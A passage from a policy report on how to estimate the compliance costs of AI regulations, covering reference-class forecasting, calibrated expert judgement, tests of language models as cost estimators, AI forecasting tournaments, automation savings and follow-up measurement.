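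Bracher and colleagues' method combines the scores of several ranges for the same quantity and splits the result into width, penalties for forecasting too high and penalties for forecasting too low. An auditor could use this split to distinguish an office whose ranges are too wide from one whose forecasts are consistently too high or too low. When scores are averaged across laws of different sizes, a single billion-dollar rule would outweigh dozens of small ones. Scoring the logarithms of the costs solves this, since it measures errors as proportions.

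A score needs an outcome, so none of this works for a law whose cost nobody measures.

### Comparison with past laws

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people forecast badly when they consider only the details of the case at hand. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), measures how far each project's cost differed from its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

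According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the UK's transport department and Treasury decided in 2004 to use the method for large transport projects. Officials choose how much risk of an overrun to accept, and the less risk they accept, the more they add to the estimate. Planners first used the method that year, on a proposed Edinburgh tram line estimated to cost £320 million.

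Reference class forecasting has a good record in project management. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the usual methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. However, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a close study of officials using the method in a budget, calls it inaccurate and argues that bias is unavoidable in estimating. Flyvbjerg concedes in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

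Laws need a reference class of their own, because the adjustments used for construction would usually make their cost estimates worse. Those adjustments add a margin because builders' estimates tend to be too low, but federal agencies' estimates of total regulatory cost are more often too high. The existing reference class for laws is small. Simpson found 18 rules for which the ratio of estimated to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2. California's regulator expects its automated-decision rules to cost $0.45 billion over ten years, and applying those two extremes gives an actual cost between $40 million and $2.2 billion.

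If a new rule is a random draw from the same population as 18 earlier ones, the chance that it falls between their lowest and highest values is 17 in 19, or about 89 percent. The earlier rules were chosen because data on them were available, and AI rules are probably not a random draw from the same population, so the true chance is unknown and likely lower. Even so, the calculation is a useful check on claims to know the cost to within 10 percent.

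The harder choice is which past rules belong in the class. The closest matches differ from one AI duty to the next.

| AI duty | Closest past rule | What happened | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit of a frontier developer | Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Estimate far too low, then costs fell | Thousands of companies helped develop audit methods, against a dozen or so AI developers |
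| Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | California's 2018 privacy law | A $55 billion estimate that probably counted too many firms | Cost depends on how many people opt out of decisions |
| Bias tests for hiring software | New York City's Local Law 144 | Few employers posted an audit | Another regulator may enforce harder |
| Changing a product to meet a standard | EPA and OSHA rules | Total cost more often too high than too low | Companies replace software faster than factories |

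People will pick the first row if they want a high figure or the last if they want a low one. An independent office could reduce this problem by choosing the class before it sees the new estimate.

A reference class should also record how costs change over time. Coates (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told Congress that compliance costs rose at first and then fell in real terms, particularly after regulators revised the auditing standard in 2007. Audit fees, adjusted for inflation, stayed nearly flat from 2012 to 2021. Coates, a former SEC general counsel, was defending the act, but companies' own surveys also show a large fall after the first year.

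The best estimate of what an outside audit costs may come from companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's report. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that the median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year it stopped being exempt, and generally leveled off the year after. Comparing each company with itself a year earlier comes close to isolating what the requirement added. The dollar figure doesn't transfer directly to frontier AI developers, which are much larger, but an analyst could use the same method when a developer first crosses a state's revenue threshold.

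### Experts and forecasters with a track record

When no past law is a good comparison, analysts have to ask experts. In structured expert judgement, they first test the experts on questions whose answers the analysts already know. For AI audits, the questions might be about how many hours companies spent on past cybersecurity audits. Each expert gives a 90 percent range for every answer. An expert whose ranges contain 18 of 20 answers is well calibrated, and one whose ranges contain nine is overconfident. The analysts then give more weight to experts whose ranges were both reliable and narrow.

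Suppose the first expert expects a risk assessment to take 200 hours and the second expects 80. The plain average is 140 hours, but if the test results justify weights of 80 and 20 percent, the weighted average is 176. At full coverage and $56.40 an hour, the extra 36 hours add $106 million to California's estimate, about half of the official total.

Testing experts can expose their overconfidence, but it can't remove a bias they all share. Shared bias is a particular risk in estimates of frontier developers' costs, which few independent experts know.

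Specialists aren't always better forecasters than careful generalists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

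A legislature could run a similar tournament on the inputs to a cost estimate. Forecasters can't usefully bet on a total cost that nobody will measure, but they can forecast anything a public agency will count. For example, they could forecast how many California businesses will report using automated technology for significant decisions in the first filings, due by April 2028. The state's forecast is 5,233. They could also forecast how many complaints Colorado's attorney general will receive in 2027 and how many safety incidents California will list in its first yearly summary. Such counts still need careful interpretation, since New York City's very low number of complaints did not mean that employers were complying.

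### Language models as estimators

Language models can produce a cost estimate in minutes. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, has tried this on several laws. In March 2025 Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies covered by California's privacy rules or by BIS's proposed reporting rule, and to estimate the hours needed to comply. The models' first-year estimates were usually close to the official figures, but they estimated much more work in later years. Rinehart concluded that officials might be systematically underestimating costs.

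Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours needed for California's risk assessments implied a cost of $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion over ten years. Rinehart compares this with an official estimate of $4.4 billion to $7.0 billion, but that official figure is wrong. California's economists put the first year at $207 million and each later year at $31 million to $62 million, or $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion over ten years. Rinehart's figure for the automated-decision rules is also about ten times too high, so the cause may be a misplaced decimal point. The models' totals are about ten times the official estimate if they contain the same mistake, and closer to a hundred times if they don't.

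In a second test, on AB 1018, Rinehart asked four models for the hours, wages and industries covered. Most of the ten-year cost estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per company, but the full range was $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold spread. Part of that spread comes from the bill, since the lowest figure is for a company that uses a system and the highest is for one that develops it. Wages ranged from $65 to $250 an hour. Grok's breakdown of staff and pay works out to $79.50 an hour, but it used $70 and $65 in its totals.

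The models differed most on coverage. Gemini listed 19 kinds of business that the bill would regulate, Grok 30, ChatGPT 65 and Claude 92. Rinehart matched the lists to state business statistics and got totals that could run into the trillions of dollars, even if only 5 percent of the businesses had to comply. At $6 million each, $1 trillion would mean about 167,000 businesses, more than three times the number the privacy regulator thinks its own law covers. Rinehart wrote that the totals were sure to be too high and advised readers not to dwell on them.

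Models can agree on a wrong estimate because developers train them on much of the same text, which includes many warnings about compliance costs from law firms and software vendors with something to sell. Averaging several models reduces the errors specific to each one but not the errors they share. Suppose each model's estimate typically has a shared error of 50 percent and an independent error of 20 percent. The typical error of one model is then 54 percent, and averaging three models lowers it only to 51 percent. Someone who judged the uncertainty only by how closely the models agree would put it at about 20 percent.

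A real test would compare the models' estimates with measured costs. It would have to use rules whose costs became public after the models were trained, because a model may simply repeat the published figure for an older rule. California's first filings will make such a test possible for estimates of coverage.

Until then, models are more useful for finding gaps than for setting totals. An analyst could ask several models which businesses a bill covers and look into every disagreement. If one model lists 19 industries and another lists 92, that suggests the bill's definition is unclear, and legislators can clarify it before they vote.

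AI systems have become good at forecasting other kinds of questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The programs' score against the humans, where zero means equal accuracy, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten humans still beat every individual program.

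In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on another benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last tested the humans in 2024, when they worked mostly alone, and that an earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown. It also argued that the benchmark's questions were unlike the sparse-data problems its clients bring.

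In its spring tournament, Metaculus asked, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a question with years of data behind it. Forecasting programs scored slightly better than human forecasters on the 21 numeric questions, too few to prove much. Estimating the cost of an AI law can require figures with no comparable history, such as the hours a company needs to explain an automated decision.

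The tournament results support choosing forecasters by their record. In the summer season, a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Adding forecasters helps only if they are good, and the same is probably true of adding language models to a cost estimate.

### When AI does part of the compliance work

Much of the work that AI laws require is reading, testing and writing documents, which AI can increasingly do. An estimate based on today's hours may be too high by the time a law applies. An analyst can allow for this by splitting the work into tasks:

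*hours with AI = hours AI can't help with + hours it can help with × (1 − time saved) + hours spent checking its work*

Suppose AI can help with 60 percent of a 120-hour risk assessment and cuts the time for that part by 80 percent, but checking the results takes ten hours. The assessment would then take 48 + 14.4 + 10 = 72.4 hours, a saving of about 40 percent. AI can't help with 48 of those hours, about two-thirds of the new total, so even a perfect tool would not reduce the total below 48.

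AI may reduce costs by less than it reduces hours. California's hourly rate was a simple average across office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and office staff earn the least. If AI did all the office staff's work, it would cut hours by a third but costs by only 15 percent. The law also requires a person to do some tasks. In Colorado, for example, a person must review appeals against automated decisions, so a company can't leave that review to software.

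Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that savings from automation can arrive slowly. A 2025 survey by the consulting firm KPMG, as summarized by the compliance software vendor Optro, found that companies' average number of key controls grew by 18 percent to 546 between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years, while the automated share fell from 21 to 17 percent. That implies about 97 automated controls before and 93 after, so all of the growth was in manual controls. The average program still took 15,581 hours and cost $2.3 million. These figures predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly companies change their procedures than of what the tools can now do.

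The number of computer systems that these reviews covered also more than doubled, to 40. AI laws may follow the same pattern, since AI makes compliance cheaper while companies add AI to more products. If the hours per system fell by 40 percent and the number of covered systems doubled, total hours would rise by 20 percent. AI could also make it easier for people to write complaints and appeals, which would increase enforcement work.

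Analysts should publish two cost schedules, one based on current tools and one that states the saving they expect from AI and the year they expect it. EPA's forecast for the renewable fuel rule shows the risk of publishing only the optimistic schedule. Analysts can measure the saving by timing the same task with and without the AI tools.

### Pilots, staged money and a duty to measure

A pilot lets analysts measure on a small scale what they would otherwise guess. Colorado's analysts assumed that 10 percent of the roughly 71,000 people affected by probation scores each year would challenge them, and that handling the challenges would take 6.0 full-time staff. The state could have tried the notices on 2,000 people first. If 200 of them had challenged their scores, the estimated challenge rate would have been 10 percent, plus or minus about 1.3 percentage points, and the staffing estimate would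 have been between 5.2 and 6.8.

Pilots of companies' costs need only modest samples too. Firms vary widely in the hours they spend, but even if the typical variation is as large as the average, timing 30 randomly chosen firms gives an average that is usually within about 36 percent of the true one. That is poor by most surveys' standards but much better than an official's unaided guess, which GAO's examples suggest can be wrong by a factor of ten. The firms should not be volunteers, who are probably better prepared than the rest. A pilot can't show how people will behave once a law is well known and lawyers advertise their help with appeals.

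Legislators can also fund enforcement in stages. Texas budgeted $4 million a year for outside experts without saying how many cases it expected. Legislators could have released $1 million at the start and the rest once the attorney general had opened a set number of investigations. The state would have lost less if the estimate was too high, and the number of cases would have become public. However, an agency may open weak cases to get the rest of the money, or may face a large lawsuit before that money arrives.

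All these methods improve only if someone later compares forecasts with results. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study when they adopt a rule, specifying the outcomes to measure, the method and the data needed. Otherwise researchers can study only the rules that happen to have data. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have required both the plan and the study for every significant federal rule.

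Germany goes further than the United States by legally requiring its government to report every year on compliance costs and on its experience with the method for estimating them, according to a federal government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2025). Another report, published by the Bundestag, has a section on measuring compliance costs again after the original estimate. The legal duty doesn't guarantee prompt reporting, though, since the 2025 report covers 2022 and 2023.

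The plan for an AI law could be short. The agency would survey a random sample of covered firms in the first and third years, because Sarbanes-Oxley costs in one year did not reliably predict costs in later years. It would ask for staff hours by type of worker, outside invoices, and which tasks the firm already did before the law passed. It would also record its own enforcement spending under a separate accounting code. Without one, Utah's auditors could not trace most of the money. A survey that took 300 firms ten hours each would cost them about $170,000 in total at California's average wage, less than 0.1% of what the state expected risk assessments to cost.

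Firms may still overstate what they spent, and they may not know what they would have done without the law. Asking them before the law takes effect, as well as after, would reduce both problems.

### Time, single numbers and misuse

Analysts who have only days to write a note can't run a survey or test a panel of experts, but most bills don't require either. Kansas's seven-day limit leaves enough time to give a low and a high figure for the input that most affects the estimate, and a template could do the arithmetic. An office could build its reference class once, between sessions, and use it for years. The slower methods make sense for the few bills that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and agencies usually have months to analyze those when they write the detailed rules.

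Legislators also have good reason to want one number, because a budget has to add up. That number should usually be the average of the simulated results, which is $401 million in the California example. The median, which half the results fall below, is $373 million. Unlike medians, averages add up correctly across many bills, so a legislature that budgeted for the median cost of every bill would tend to run short. The range can appear beside the budgeted number as a guide to how much money to keep in reserve.

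The more serious worry is that people will quote whichever end of a range suits them, as Mueller did with the €400,000 cost for a small firm. Publishing the chance that the cost will fall beyond each end makes this harder to do unnoticed. An opponent of California's rules could still quote $661 million, but anyone could reply that the chance of a higher cost was one in ten in the same analysis. Agencies can also misuse ranges by making them so wide that no outcome could prove them wrong. The interval score penalizes excessive width, but only if somebody measures the actual cost and calculates the score.
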